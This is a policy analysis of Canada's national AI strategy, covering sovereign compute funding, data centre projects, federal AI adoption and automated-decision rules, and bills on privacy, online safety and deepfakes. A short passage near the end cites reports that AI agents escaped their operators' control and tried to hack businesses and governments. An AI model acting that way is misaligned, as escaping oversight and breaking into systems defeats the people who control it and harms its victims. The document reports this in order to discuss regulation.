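The second programme will pay for a public supercomputer. ISED's *Program guide* is looser about ownership, since a Canadian organisation may lease the equipment if the contract gives it control, but stricter about technical control. The organisation must have enough expertise, and enough access to suppliers' code, to review changes to the software and firmware (the basic software built into hardware). The guide is inconsistent about foreign interference. One passage calls for safeguards that "limit instances" in which a foreign party can restrict use of the machine, and another requires that a foreign party "cannot" do so. A machine with foreign-made chips may be able to meet only the weaker standard.

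A spokesperson for ISED told McIntyre that the fund's definition applies only to the fund. The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, wants similar criteria for federal contracts in general, so that public money does not go to foreign companies.

### Build, partner or buy

AI for All calls the government's approach to infrastructure "build-partner-buy". Canada will build key capabilities itself whenever possible, and partner with trusted allies or buy existing products "when appropriate", a phrase vague enough to justify almost any purchase.

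ISED estimates that Canada's commercial users will need 5,500 megawatts (MW) of AI computing by 2030. The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw. Canada now has about 300 MW of AI data centre capacity, according to a Boston Consulting Group figure cited in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026).

| | Capacity | Share of 5,500 MW |
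|---|---|---|
| All AI data centres in Canada now, including foreign-owned ones | 300 MW | 5% |
| Budget 2026 pledge for Canadian AI companies | 500 MW | 9% |
| Proposed federal partnerships by 2030 | 850 MW | 15% |
| Upper limit of those partnerships, with no date | 2,300 MW | 42% |

Even at the upper limit, 3,200 MW would have to come from elsewhere. ISED expects hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to supply much of it, and welcomes their investment. It also concedes that estimates of demand vary. If Canada needed only 4,000 MW, the 850 MW would cover 21%.

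The 850 MW is also a proposal. When the strategy came out, the government was still finalising its partnerships for data centres that can grow to at least 100 MW each. It is unclear whether the 850 MW includes the 500 MW pledged in the November budget.

#### The earlier $2 billion

Most of the direct federal money dates from the 2024 budget, which set aside $2 billion over five years. ISED's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* divides it into three parts:

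- up to $700 million for the AI Compute Challenge, which supports commercial AI data centres
- up to $1 billion for public supercomputing, including up to $200 million to expand existing public systems and a smaller secure facility for government and industry research
- up to $300 million for the Compute Access Fund.

These sums are small beside the cost of data centres. The telecommunications company Bell plans to spend $50 billion on 1,200 MW in Saskatchewan, or about $42 million per megawatt. The energy company EverWind plans to spend $10 billion on 95 MW in Nova Scotia, or about $105 million per megawatt. The two totals probably cover different things, since chips can cost more than the building that houses them. At these rates, 850 MW would cost between $35 billion and $90 billion, and the whole AI Compute Challenge would pay for at most 2% of that. The government therefore needs private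 investors for nearly all of the capacity.

#### The public supercomputer

The supercomputer is the clearest example of "build". The government originally set aside up to $705 million for it, according to a Government of Canada release (2025). The programme now offers about $890 million over seven years to build and run it, according to its guide. A university or non-profit organisation must lead the project. Applications closed on 1 June 2026, and the government does not appear to have named a winner.

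At the cost per megawatt of the two private projects, $890 million would buy between 8 and 21 MW, and less after running costs. Some of the fastest public research machines draw 20 to 30 MW, so the new system could compare respectably with them. It could not train models on the scale of the leading AI companies, and it would hardly change the national total.

AI for All promises the supercomputer by 2031. The guide asks for significant service sooner, about 18 months after the winner signs an agreement. If the winner signed in January 2027, researchers could start using the machine around July 2028. ISED warns applicants that prices for advanced chips have risen sharply and may rise again, so a delay could also mean a smaller machine.

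Canada is adding to this capacity through partnership. *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (McLauchlan, 30 October 2026) reports a broad agreement with the European Commission that includes the EU's supercomputer programme. A machine in Europe would be under European law, so Canada would not control it, but Canadian researchers could use it if they lost access to American services. This would probably cost much less than a second Canadian machine.

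#### The Compute Access Fund

The access fund is the "buy" part of the approach. AI for All added $700 million to the original $300 million because demand had far exceeded it. The fund serves companies with fewer than 500 employees that build AI products and have compute costs between $100,000 and $5 million, according to Riehl. They must already have revenue or a substantial investment round. By 26 November 2026, the government had committed $118 million to 89 companies, an average of about $1.3 million each. At that average, the full $1 billion would support about 750 companies, roughly one in five of the 3,500 that ISED counts as developing AI. The latest call for proposals is only for health and life sciences.

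The new rates strongly favour Canadian providers. A company with a $1 million bill from a foreign subsidiary pays $500,000 of it, but would pay only $200,000 if the provider were Canadian-owned. If the Canadian provider charged $2.5 million for the same service, the company would still pay $500,000, but taxpayers would pay $2 million instead of $500,000.

Competition should keep prices well below that limit if there are enough Canadian providers. But computing capacity is very scarce at present. Ali Asaria of the start-up Transformer Lab told BetaKit that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price". Part of a subsidy for buyers may therefore simply raise prices, at least until providers build more.

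#### Guarantees for start-ups

The budget pledge of 500 MW is meant to deal with this shortage. Developers usually need long contracts with reliable customers before a bank will lend them the money for a data centre. They can now choose among customers, and Scott reports that they tend to prefer large foreign companies with good credit to Canadian start-ups. The start-ups cannot get computing without long contracts, which they cannot credibly offer until they have grown.

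The government plans to use offtake agreements, which are promises to buy a project's output, and backstops, which are guarantees in case other buyers fail to pay. It still has to work out the details. Start-ups could, for example, form a pool and together promise to buy $100 million of computing a year. If companies responsible for $30 million of that went bankrupt, and the data centre resold two-thirds of their share at the same price, the government would owe $10 million. If demand for AI computing stayed high, the government might never pay anything.

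Many start-ups could fail at the same time, most likely in a slump, when the data centre could not find new customers to replace them. The government could then owe most of the $30 million or more every year until the contracts ended. Guarantees look cheap in a budget because the government pays for them later, if at all.

### Projects at the end of 2026

The government's call for large data centres ran from 15 January to 15 February 2026. It was meant to lead to memoranda of understanding with promising projects, according to ISED's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres*. Such a memorandum usually records an intention to work together without committing either side to spend money. The law firm Torys noted at the time that the announcement gave few details of how a memorandum would lead to support for a project (*Canada promotes investment in sovereign, large‑scale AI data centres*,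 2026).

On 11 May the Government of Canada (2026) announced that it was working with Telus, another large telecommunications company, on data centres in British Columbia. The two had signed a memorandum but committed no public money, according to iPhone in Canada (2026). Telus planned to expand its centre in Kamloops and open two in Vancouver with the property developer Westbank. Telus had secured 85 MW from BC Hydro, the provincial power company, and wanted to reach more than 150 MW by 2032, according to TelecomTV's *Telus and Government of Canada advance work to scale Canada’s sovereign AI*.

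On 15 November, Telus withdrew from both Vancouver projects, which had been among the first to advance under the federal initiative (BetaKit, *Telus pulls out of two government-backed AI data centres in Vancouver*, 2026). Galea and Castaldo (2026) mention heavy local opposition and a change in the company's AI investment strategy in *Telus pulls out of two planned Vancouver AI data centres*. Six months after the announcement, Telus and the government had still not finalised the terms of their agreement.

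The table lists these projects with the two large private ones. The government does not appear to have published a full list of the memoranda it has signed.

| Project | Companies | Capacity | Power supply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver, two sites | Westbank; Telus until November | Up to 163 MW | Part of 85 MW from BC Hydro | Westbank is continuing with a new partner that it has not named |
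| Kamloops, British Columbia | Telus | Part of the original 150 MW plan | Part of the same 85 MW | Expansion due to open in 2026 |
| Saskatchewan | Bell | 300 MW, growing to 1,200 MW | Still needed for the expansion | Expansion depends on a memorandum |
| Cape Breton, Nova Scotia | EverWind, with Anthropic as client | 95 MW | Unclear | Due to open in late 2027 |

It is unclear how much of the Vancouver capacity the government counted in its 850 MW. If it counted all 163 MW and Westbank built none of it, the remaining 687 MW would cover about 12% of expected demand instead of 15%.

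At full size, Bell's plan would make up the loss several times over. Hale (2026), in *New $50 billion buildout investment will build Canada’s largest data center*, gives the capacity as 1.2 GW, but Friesen (2026), in *Bell's Saskatchewan AI expansion rests on a memorandum*, points out that growth from 300 MW to that figure still needs customers, power and approvals. Three-quarters of the capacity could therefore come late or never.

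Canadian ownership of a data centre does not guarantee that Canadian companies can use it. EverWind is a Canadian company, but *Anthropic revealed as client for EverWind’s $10B Nova Scotia data centre* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the centre will run the Claude models of Anthropic, an American AI developer. The province may gain jobs and tax revenue, but if Anthropic uses the whole centre, Canadian start-ups will get no computing power from it.

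### Electricity, water and local consent

If data centres drew 5.5 GW all year, they would use about 48 terawatt-hours of electricity, or roughly 8% of what Canada generates. The 850 MW of partnerships would use a little over 1%. That is manageable for the country, but a data centre draws its power from one provincial grid and often from one part of it.

Canada's national electricity mix is a poor guide to the emissions from new data centres. ISED stresses in the strategy that more than 83% of the country's electricity comes from renewable and other low-emission sources. But more than 90% of planned AI data centre projects are in Alberta, where the grid has relatively high emissions, according to DLA Piper's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026). A 100 MW data centre running constantly on gas power would emit about 350,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while one on hydro power would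 emit very little. The law firm also found no specific environmental standards for data centres in the strategy.

New electricity supply will come slowly. The government wants to double the electricity system by 2050 and is backing a $70 billion hydro project in Labrador with $10 billion (Digital Journal, *Canada puts $10B behind landmark $70B electricity build*, 2026). The project would add 14,000 MW, far more than all the planned data centres need. But large dams and transmission lines often take a decade to build, so the project can do little for data centres due to open by 2030. Until it is built, data centres will compete for power with homes, factories and electric cars.

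Households could also end up paying for data centres through their electricity bills. If a utility spent $1 billion on power lines for a data centre it expected to stay for 20 years, but the centre closed after five, other customers might have to cover most of the remaining $750 million. A utility can prevent this by making the data centre pay in advance or sign a contract that lasts as long as the equipment.

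In September 2026 the federal government published principles saying that data centres should protect electricity customers, limit water use, show local benefits and add strategic value (Kervin (2026), in *Canada sets framework for responsible data centre development*). Twenty-three organisations, including Google, Meta, Bell and Anthropic, signed a pledge that their facilities would not raise power prices or waste water (Hemmadi (2026), in *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits*). Such a pledge is useful mainly if outsiders can check it. The supercomputer programme sets a better example, because applicants must estimate how many millions of litres of water they will draw and discharge each year and report how efficiently they use power. The government could ask the same of every data centre it supports.

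The principles came too late to save Telus's part in the Vancouver projects, and they might not have helped. Residents who object to a data centre in the middle of a city may not care about its strategic value. Ottawa also has limited power over such disputes, since cities control most land use and provincial utilities or regulators decide who gets electricity. A project outside a city might meet less opposition from neighbours, but it could need new power lines and might affect Indigenous lands.

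### Chips and competition from the large cloud companies

Canada makes almost none of the advanced chips that AI needs. Telus intended to put about 63,000 chips from the American company Nvidia into the two Vancouver centres. AI for All promises to strengthen chip design and production, partly by turning a federal photonics facility into a separate company, but ISED accepts that Canada depends on foreign factories for its main AI chips. Tenstorrent, a chip designer founded in Toronto, is lobbying Ottawa for data centre funding and sovereign AI contracts, according to The Logic. Buying its chips could reduce dependence on Nvidia, but foreign factories would still have to make them.

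Control over the operator of a data centre is worth having even if the chips are foreign, although it costs more than its supporters sometimes admit. A foreign government can stop a cloud service within hours, but a ban on chip exports would take years to have its full effect, as the installed chips wore out or became too slow. Canada could use that time to find other suppliers.

It is harder to judge whether Canadian providers can compete with the hyperscalers. The hyperscalers buy chips and power in bulk and spread the cost of their software over millions of customers. They also sell databases, security tools and other services that work together, so a customer that moves to a Canadian provider may have to rebuild much of its system. An 80% subsidy offsets a large price difference but doesn't replace missing services, and companies with 500 or more employees cannot get it.

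Canadian providers are doing well for now. Telus told reporters in May that its first AI data centre, in Rimouski, had sold out. But almost anyone with chips can sell computing while it is scarce. If supply catches up with demand, Canadian providers will have to compete harder for customers. By then the access fund may have spent its $1 billion, and providers that had relied on subsidised customers could lose them quickly.

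### What is still open

The government has yet to make several large decisions, which involve enough departments to be suitable for the National Council to consider. Some of its members would first need to declare their companies' interests in data centres or cloud services.

The most urgent choice is how to design the 500 MW guarantees. If the government supported only Canadian-owned data centres that served only Canadian companies, it might get very few, because start-ups are risky customers. A better rule might let a 100 MW centre sell 70 MW to a foreign company with good credit if it reserved the other 30 MW for Canadian users at the market price. The foreign contract would make the loan cheaper and reduce the amount taxpayers had to guarantee.

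The government also has to decide how widely to apply the access fund's definition of "sovereign". A strict test makes sense for hospital records but would be an unnecessary expense for a company that uses AI to sort public weather data. Officials should choose the winner for the supercomputer, but the council could advise on how much time to reserve for industry and who will pay for new chips. The present funding ends in 2033, when the first chips may be about five years old.

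The council could do the most good by asking how much sovereign computing Canada needs. The strategy compares its plans with total commercial demand, much of which is not critical. If American services stopped, hospitals, banks, power companies and emergency services would need enough Canadian computing to keep working, but a company that makes advertising videos could wait. The government has not published an estimate of that minimum. If it were 500 MW, the planned 850 MW would be ample, and the government could spend the rest of its effort on backup software and spare chips. If it were 2,000 MW, the government would need most of the 2,300 MW it has set as an upper limit, and would need to set a date for reaching it.

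## AI in federal public services

The federal government can spread AI most directly in its own departments, because it decides what they buy and use. In September 2026 it gave much of this work to Patrick Pichette's Digital Transformation Agency (officially Digital Transformation Canada).

### What the agency is

Digital Transformation Canada is the Office of Digital Transformation that ISED promised in *AI for All*, under a new name. The government launched it on 3 September, according to Morrison's *'Digital transformation' office to make federal sites more user-friendly* (2026). It takes over Shared Services Canada, which runs networks, data centres and email for more than 145 federal organisations. It also absorbs the Canadian Digital Service, a smaller team that builds online services, and "selected functions" of the Treasury Board Secretariat and the procurement department. The Prime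 Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada* (2026) does not identify those functions.

Parliament has not yet given the agency its own legal basis. The government included the necessary legislation in its budget bill, C-43, which had passed only first reading by 30 November. Until the bill becomes law, the agency presumably relies on the powers of the bodies it is absorbing. Those powers cover shared equipment and purchasing, so a department that pays benefits would probably still decide for itself whether to use AI to sort applications.

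The 2026 budget gives the agency a $1 billion Government Transformation Fund over five years, on top of the budget it inherited from Shared Services Canada. Spread evenly over 145 organisations, the fund comes to about $1.4 million each per year. It is for information technology projects in general, although Pringle describes it as money for adopting AI. A week after the budget, Osborne (2026), in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?*, found no further details of what the fund would pay for.

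Some of it could sensibly go to fixing existing services, including how people sign in. A chatbot will not help someone who cannot log in, and in 2024 the Auditor General counted 90 ways to sign in to federal websites.

Past attempts at reform are discouraging. The Canadian Digital Service had high hopes of changing how government delivers services, but "it didn't work out that way," former employee Sean Boots (2026) writes in *I hoped the system would have had more capacity for institutional reform*. The new agency is much larger and controls more of the equipment, which should help. Governance Matters (2026) argues in *Implementing AI in Government* that putting digital policy and money in one place gives the agency a better chance of connecting the parts of the system. But the head of the Defence Investment Agency, another Carney creation led by a recruit from business, was reportedly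 about to leave in September because the bureaucracy frustrated him, according to Hemmadi (2026) in *Ottawa taps Patrick Pichette to lead new digital transformation agency*.

### Why its head sits on the council

The government has not explained why Pichette sits on the National Council ex officio. The likely reason is that the council's subjects include "government transformation" and his agency would carry out much of the advice. He can tell the other members, for example, that a proposal depends on replacing a 30-year-old database first. If the seat belonged to him personally, the council would lose its link to the agency when he changed jobs.

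The seat also gives Pichette access to Carney that most agency heads lack. He formally answers to Joël Lightbound, the minister of government transformation, not to Evan Solomon, the AI minister. If Pichette and Lightbound disagreed about an AI project, Carney might hear Pichette's view first.

The Conservative Party of Canada criticized his appointment, calling the agency Carney's 13th new bureaucracy and pointing out that Pichette had given the maximum donation to Carney's leadership campaign. A donation does not make him unqualified, and few Canadians have managed technology spending on the scale he did at Google.

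### The rules for automated decisions

Departments that want to use AI to make or support decisions about people must follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board introduced in 2019 and has revised several times. The directive covers systems that only recommend or sort, as well as those that decide alone, but exempts national security systems.

Before launch, the department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, an online questionnaire about the system and its likely effects. The questions cover subjects including the reason for the project, the type of algorithm, the source of the data and how easily the department could reverse a wrong decision. Each answer earns points, and the total, as a share of the maximum, puts the system at one of four levels.

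| Level | Score | Expected effect on people | Who may make the final decision | Expert review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system | None | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system | At least one expert | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | A person | At least one expert | The head of the department |
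| IV | 76–100% | Very high; permanent | A person | At least two experts | The Treasury Board |

At every level, the department must publish the assessment, test its data for bias, monitor results and tell people how to challenge a decision. The duties to notify people, explain refusals and train staff are stricter at higher levels.

The main weakness is that departments assess themselves. An official who wants to launch a system has a reason to describe its effects as moderate, and no independent regulator checks the score. The Treasury Board can act against a department that breaks the directive, but a person harmed by a system would normally have to appeal or go to court. The agency could make this weakness worse if the "selected functions" it takes from the Treasury Board Secretariat included oversight of the directive, because it would then be responsible for both speeding up AI and overseeing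 it.

### A tool that sorts benefit applications

Suppose a department receives 100,000 disability benefit applications a year and wants to use AI to sort them. The tool would send simple cases for quick approval and the rest to officers, and only officers could refuse an application. The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making would still apply, because the sorting supports a decision.

The department would score points for using sensitive medical data, for affecting people's income and perhaps for using an algorithm that is hard to explain. It might score fewer because officers make the refusals. A total of 56% of the maximum, for example, would put the system at level III. A person would then have to make every final decision, including the quick approvals, and the head of the department would have to approve the launch.

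The questionnaire also awards points for safeguards, such as consulting outside groups, testing for bias and keeping records. If a department gets at least 80% of these points, the tool's impact score falls by 15%. Here the score would drop from 56% to 47.6%, which is level II, and the tool could approve applications without an officer.

Lowering a tool's score for safeguards is reasonable, since a well-tested tool is less likely to make mistakes. But good records do not make a mistake less serious for the person it affects. If the department later let the tool refuse applications too, the lower score could remove the officer from decisions where one is most needed. The strategy's promise of human oversight for "meaningful decisions" does not mention the four levels. Requiring a person to make every decision to refuse a benefit, whatever the tool's score, would remove that risk.

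Sorting applications can cause harm even when officers make all the refusals. If the tool sent 70% of eligible English-speaking applicants for quick approval but only 60% of eligible French-speaking ones, then out of 20,000 eligible French-speaking applicants, 2,000 more would wait in the slow queue than if the 70% rate applied to both groups. ISED promises that federal AI systems will work equally well in both languages, so the department should compare the two rates before launch and publish the result.

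### Results so far

The immigration department has used a similar method since 2018. Its software identifies routine applications for visitor visas, and officers handle the others and make all refusals. In 2022 the department reported that it assessed routine files 87% faster with the software. That is a large gain in speed, but to judge the system fairly, outsiders would also need to know how often it wrongly approved people and how much longer those with non-routine applications waited.

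The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, did much worse. In an October 2025 report, the Auditor General found that it answered two of six tax questions correctly, while other publicly available chatbots answered five. Six questions is a very small test. Still, the same audit found that the agency's call-centre staff answered general questions about personal taxes accurately only 17% of the time, so better AI could help taxpayers considerably. Charlie was an old system that the agency kept while the technology improved, so a good AI policy has to make tools easy to replace as well as to buy.

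The directive would probably not have caught Charlie's mistakes, because a chatbot that gives general information does not decide anyone's taxes. Its wrong answers can still lead someone to miss a deduction or pay a penalty. A simple remedy would be to require departments to test public chatbots regularly on a few hundred common questions and publish the scores.

In late 2025 the Treasury Board Secretariat published its first register of federal AI uses, which listed more than 400 systems. By then, departments had published only a few dozen impact assessments. Many systems on the register were still in development or did not affect decisions about people. Some, such as CANChat, Shared Services Canada's chatbot for public servants, mainly help staff with routine writing. The small number of assessments therefore does not prove that departments broke the rules. The register would be more useful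 if each entry linked to an assessment or explained why the system did not need one.

Federal AI will soon affect more people outside government. Job Bank, the federal job-search website, is getting $50 million over five years, partly for AI that matches people with vacancies. If the matching worked badly, some job-seekers might never see suitable jobs, and they would have no decision to appeal because nobody had formally refused them.

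### The government as anchor customer

Ottawa could be a very good anchor customer (a large, reliable buyer whose orders help a young company grow). Shared Services Canada alone is among the largest buyers of information technology in North America, according to its *Ministerial Transition 2025* (2025). In *AI for All*, ISED expects the Buy Canadian policy to give growing companies revenue and "validation", meaning proof for foreign customers that a demanding buyer trusts the product.

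So far the policy has suited steel producers better than software companies. The Government of Canada's *Legislation passes to implement Budget 2025* (2026) puts its funding at nearly $186 million over five years and singles out steel, aluminium and softwood lumber. The policy began with contracts of at least $25 million, which few AI start-ups could win. When Hemmadi wrote in September, Ottawa had bought only small pilots and tests from Cohere and Ada, another Canadian AI company. Trade agreements also restrict favouritism in larger contracts, with some exceptions, such as for national security.

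The main risk of buying Canadian is paying more for a worse product. Suppose a department needs software to read a million forms a year for five years. A foreign company bids $10 million and a Canadian one $12 million. The Canadian software misreads 3% of forms and the foreign software 2%, so the Canadian software would make 50,000 more errors over the contract. Correcting them at $40 each would cost $2 million. Including the $2 million difference in price, buying Canadian would cost $4 million more.

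This could still be a good decision if the contract helped the company win large export orders, or if the forms were sensitive enough to need a supplier under Canadian control. But the department would pay the extra cost while others benefited, so its managers would have good reason to resist. The Government Transformation Fund could pay the difference, which would protect the department's budget and show taxpayers how much they were spending to support the company. A short first contract, renewed only if the software met a published accuracy target, would limit the damage from a bad choice.

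Simpler federal purchasing might help Canadian companies more than preferential treatment. Start-ups have long complained that federal buying involves too much paperwork and favours multinationals, Hemmadi reports, and earlier programmes to fix this failed or shrank. Pichette asked for faster decisions when he sat on the AI Strategy Task Force. A simpler process would also help foreign start-ups, but it would let Canadian companies win contracts without costing taxpayers more.

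Pichette, who had urged Ottawa to favour Cohere, now runs the agency in charge of much federal technology buying. In November, a House of Commons committee questioned him about his relationship with the company, whose board he had sat on. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *Feds hire Wealthsimple CTO for executive role at Digital Transformation Canada* that he left Inovia and all his board seats before taking the job, and that he said any remaining interest in Inovia's funds would go into a blind trust.

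A blind trust works well for ordinary shares because the owner soon stops knowing what the trustee holds. It works less well for a stake in a venture fund, which is hard to sell. If Pichette has kept such a stake, he could reasonably guess that it still includes Cohere. It would be safest for someone else to decide on Cohere's contracts and for the agency to announce this.

### The innovation fellows

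ISED also promised a Prime Minister's Innovation Fellows Program, which would bring technical experts into government to help it choose, buy and run AI systems. The government appears to be delivering this through the agency's new fellowship programme. Fellows come through the Build Canada Exchange, a scheme for temporary assignments from the private sector, and are supposed to pass on their skills to permanent staff.

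Pringle gives the fellowship budget as $17.6 million over five years, while Osborne gives $21.8 million. If each fellow cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, the budget would pay for roughly 14 fellows at a time on Pringle's figure and 17 on Osborne's. That is too few to run many projects in a government this size, but enough to improve some large purchases. An expert who spotted one unworkable $20 million contract would save more than the lower of the two budget figures.

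The agency has already recruited its chief product and technology officer, Diederik van Liere, through the Exchange, and announced his appointment on 3 December. He was chief technology officer at Wealthsimple, an online finance company in which Pichette led an investment while at Inovia. Van Liere will stop his day-to-day work at Wealthsimple but remain with the company. Wealthsimple sells tax software, so he should stay out of any decision about free government tax filing. Fellows from AI suppliers would need similar limits, and the government could publish each fellow's employer and the subjects the fellow must avoid.

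### Jobs and human oversight

The government is adopting AI while it shrinks the public service. Pringle reports that the government remains "on track" for a 10% cut by 2029. To do the same work, the remaining staff would each have to produce about 11% more. Pichette told the committee that he wants digital tools and AI to simplify processes, but it is unclear how much of that increase the government expects them to provide.

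In early 2025, the federal Translation Bureau planned to cut 339 positions over five years, about a quarter of its staff, as departments turned to machine translation. It planned to do this mainly by not replacing people who left, so nobody had to be laid off, but young translators lost a large employer. The Canadian Association of Professional Employees, which represents the translators, objected that quality would suffer.

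NUPGE argues that collective bargaining is the most effective way for workers to influence AI, and criticises AI for All for not proposing stronger labour laws. Federal employees already have some protection, since many of their collective agreements require 180 days' notice of major technological change. Notice gives a union time to negotiate retraining, but it doesn't let the union stop a harmful system. The joint oversight committee that PIPSC wants could do more than the notice requirement if it saw error rates and complaints as well as launch plans.

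NUPGE also warns that AI used without human oversight has already led to human rights violations. Job cuts could weaken that oversight even where the directive requires it. An officer who checks 60 files in a 7.5-hour day has 7.5 minutes for each. If the office lost 10% of its officers but had the same number of files, that would fall to 6 minutes and 45 seconds, and the easiest way to save time would be to accept whatever the system recommended. Departments could publish how often officers overrule each system. A rate near zero would be a good reason to recheck a sample of files, though it might mean that the system was excellent.

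## AI safety and the protection of democracy

Two of the National Council's six subjects, making AI safer and protecting democracy, cover harms too different for any single law to deal with well. A teenager whose classmate has made a fake nude picture of her needs it taken down quickly. A voter who hears a candidate's cloned voice needs to learn before polling day that it is fake. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) broke into a power company's computers, it could harm people who have never used AI.

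| Risk | Main law in force | Main promises and proposals | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to individuals | Federal privacy act, Criminal Code | Bill C-34 on online safety, Bill C-36 on privacy | C-34 in committee; MPs starting on C-36 |
| Harm to elections and public debate | Canada Elections Act, foreign interference offences | A general promise in AI for All; labels on AI content in C-34 | No mechanism or date in the strategy |
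| Dangers from the most capable models | No specific law | Paris declaration, more money for CAISI, certification | Voluntary or not yet running |

### Privacy

Canada's privacy law for companies, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), was written two decades before chatbots became popular, but it covers personal data that companies use to train AI. The Privacy Commissioner, who reports to Parliament rather than to a minister, can investigate a company but cannot fine it. Complaints under the act more than doubled in 2025–26, and companies reported nearly 700 breaches affecting more than 20 million Canadians, according to DLA Piper.

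AI minister Evan Solomon introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026 to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules. The bill would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for children's data, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026). It would also give people rights over automated decisions and allow fines of up to $25 million or 5% of a company's global revenue. But Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) puts the likely start date at about 2030.

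C-36 has no section on AI like the one in the bill that failed in 2025, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. C-36 is also at an early stage. Morin (2026), in *Le projet de loi C-36 à l'étude*, reported on 1 December that MPs were taking it up and that the Bloc Québécois agreed with it in principle, which suggests a second reading debate.

The main dispute over Bill C-36 is who would enforce it. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, objects in *Fix Bill C-36* that the bill takes enforcement away from the Privacy Commissioner and gives it to a new Digital Safety Commission, whose members cabinet would appoint and which would report to Solomon. The group thinks a minister who courts AI investors should not oversee privacy. The objection is strong, and the failed AI bill had a similar weakness. But a single regulator could deal with a chatbot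 that both mishandled a child's data and gave the child dangerous advice. Experts disagree about combining privacy and online safety enforcement, according to Global News' *How the federal government’s proposed digital regulator would work*. The government could keep a single regulator and make it more independent by having the commission report to Parliament.

### Children, chatbots and deepfakes

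Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, is further along. The government introduced it on 10 June, and the Commons heritage committee has one more day of public testimony before turning to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Liberals have a majority, so Marc Miller, the culture minister, can largely decide which amendments pass.

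The *Safe Social Media Act*, Bill C-34, is best known for barring people under 16 from social media accounts until a platform has an approved safety plan. It would also create Canada's first duties written specifically for AI chatbots. A chatbot service would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and harmful behaviour, and take emergency measures in a crisis (Government of Canada, 2026). It could not let a chatbot pose as a human (DLA Piper, 2026). Penalties could reach $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and $20 million or 5% for offences (McCarthy Tétrault, *Bill C-34*).

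The crisis duty will be hard to write well. Defending the bill in committee, Miller cited the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police. But suppose a chatbot had a million Canadian users, ten of whom were planning violence, and its warning system caught nine of them but wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else. The police would get nine correct reports and about 1,000 false ones. That error rate would be acceptable if companies had to show flagged users a crisis line, but not if officers were sent to their homes.

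*Regulator First, Rules Later* (Geist, 2026) counts roughly 50 important decisions that the bill leaves to cabinet or to a commission that does not exist yet. Some delegation is sensible because chatbots change faster than Parliament can amend a law, but MPs are voting on an age ban without knowing what a platform must do to be exempt from it.

The ban could also create privacy risks. Platforms could recognise most adults from their past activity, but anyone close to 16 would have to provide photo identification or a face scan. MediaPolicy.ca warns that the ban might come into force before the commission can approve any safety plans. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, advised MPs to delay the ban until the commission can approve them, which would reduce the number of age checks. The ban may also face a challenge under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.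 Department of Justice Canada's analysis, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages. A French court blocked a similar ban in August.

The Criminal Code already covers AI-made sexual images of children. It also bans sharing adults' intimate images without consent, but Parliament wrote that offence with real recordings in mind. In December 2025, the government proposed Bill C-16, which would explicitly cover deepfakes. Criminal law can punish the person who made an image, but it is usually too slow to stop the image spreading, so victims also need platforms to act.

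### Elections and public debate

The Canada Elections Act bans some false statements about candidates, as well as impersonating a candidate, party or election official to mislead people. A 2024 law added offences for secretly interfering in Canadian politics on behalf of a foreign power. A deepfake could break either law, but the chief electoral officer has asked Parliament to clarify that the impersonation ban covers manipulated voices and images.

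Timing is a bigger problem than wording. If a cloned voice of a candidate announced her withdrawal two days before an election, investigators would probably still be looking for its maker when the polls closed. During campaigns, a panel of five senior public servants, including the prime minister's national security and intelligence adviser (Jody Thomas's former post), can warn the public about a threat to the election. But the panel has a high threshold for speaking publicly, because a warning could itself influence the vote, and it made no such announcement in the elections of 2019, 2021 or 2025. A fake that affected one district might never meet that threshold.

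In *AI for All*, ISED promises to protect elections from AI-enabled misinformation and foreign interference. DLA Piper found no mechanism or timeline for doing so. The next general election is due in October 2029, so the government has time to set up better protections, such as a faster way for candidates to confirm that a recording is fake and for platforms to send the correction to people who have seen it.

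C-34 would help a little by making social media companies label synthetic content, but a label does not show whether the content is true. A misleading clip cut from a real speech would need no label, even though a party's AI illustration of an accurate claim about hospital waits could get one. ISED also plans to work on watermarks, hidden signals that mark content as AI-made, but these work only if the tool that made the content adds them.

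The bill's treatment of hateful content raises the opposite concern, that measures meant to protect public debate could restrict it. MediaPolicy.ca explains that C-34 would require platforms to address hate speech in their safety plans, but not to remove it. A company might still remove lawful political speech to avoid a large fine. A fair compromise would be to make platforms report how much content they remove and how often they reverse a decision on appeal.

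### What binds developers of advanced models

The harms above involve people misusing AI or companies running it carelessly. The most capable models could also do serious damage that nobody intended. Nichols (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that AI agents have already escaped their operators' control and tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. BetaKit, which published the article, has also reported one such attempt against Canada.

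Hacking is a crime in Canada, but prosecutors have to prove that a person meant to do it. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network while doing an ordinary task, its developer would probably not have committed a crime. The hospital could sue for negligence, but it would have to show what a careful developer would have done, and no Canadian law sets that standard.

| Measure | What it asks of a developer | Binding in Canada now? |
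|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA | Handle personal data lawfully and report serious breaches | Yes |
| Criminal, competition and negligence law | Avoid crimes, misleading claims and careless harm | Yes, but mostly after the harm |
| Terms of the federal investment in Cohere | Keep working with CAISI | On Cohere only, by agreement |
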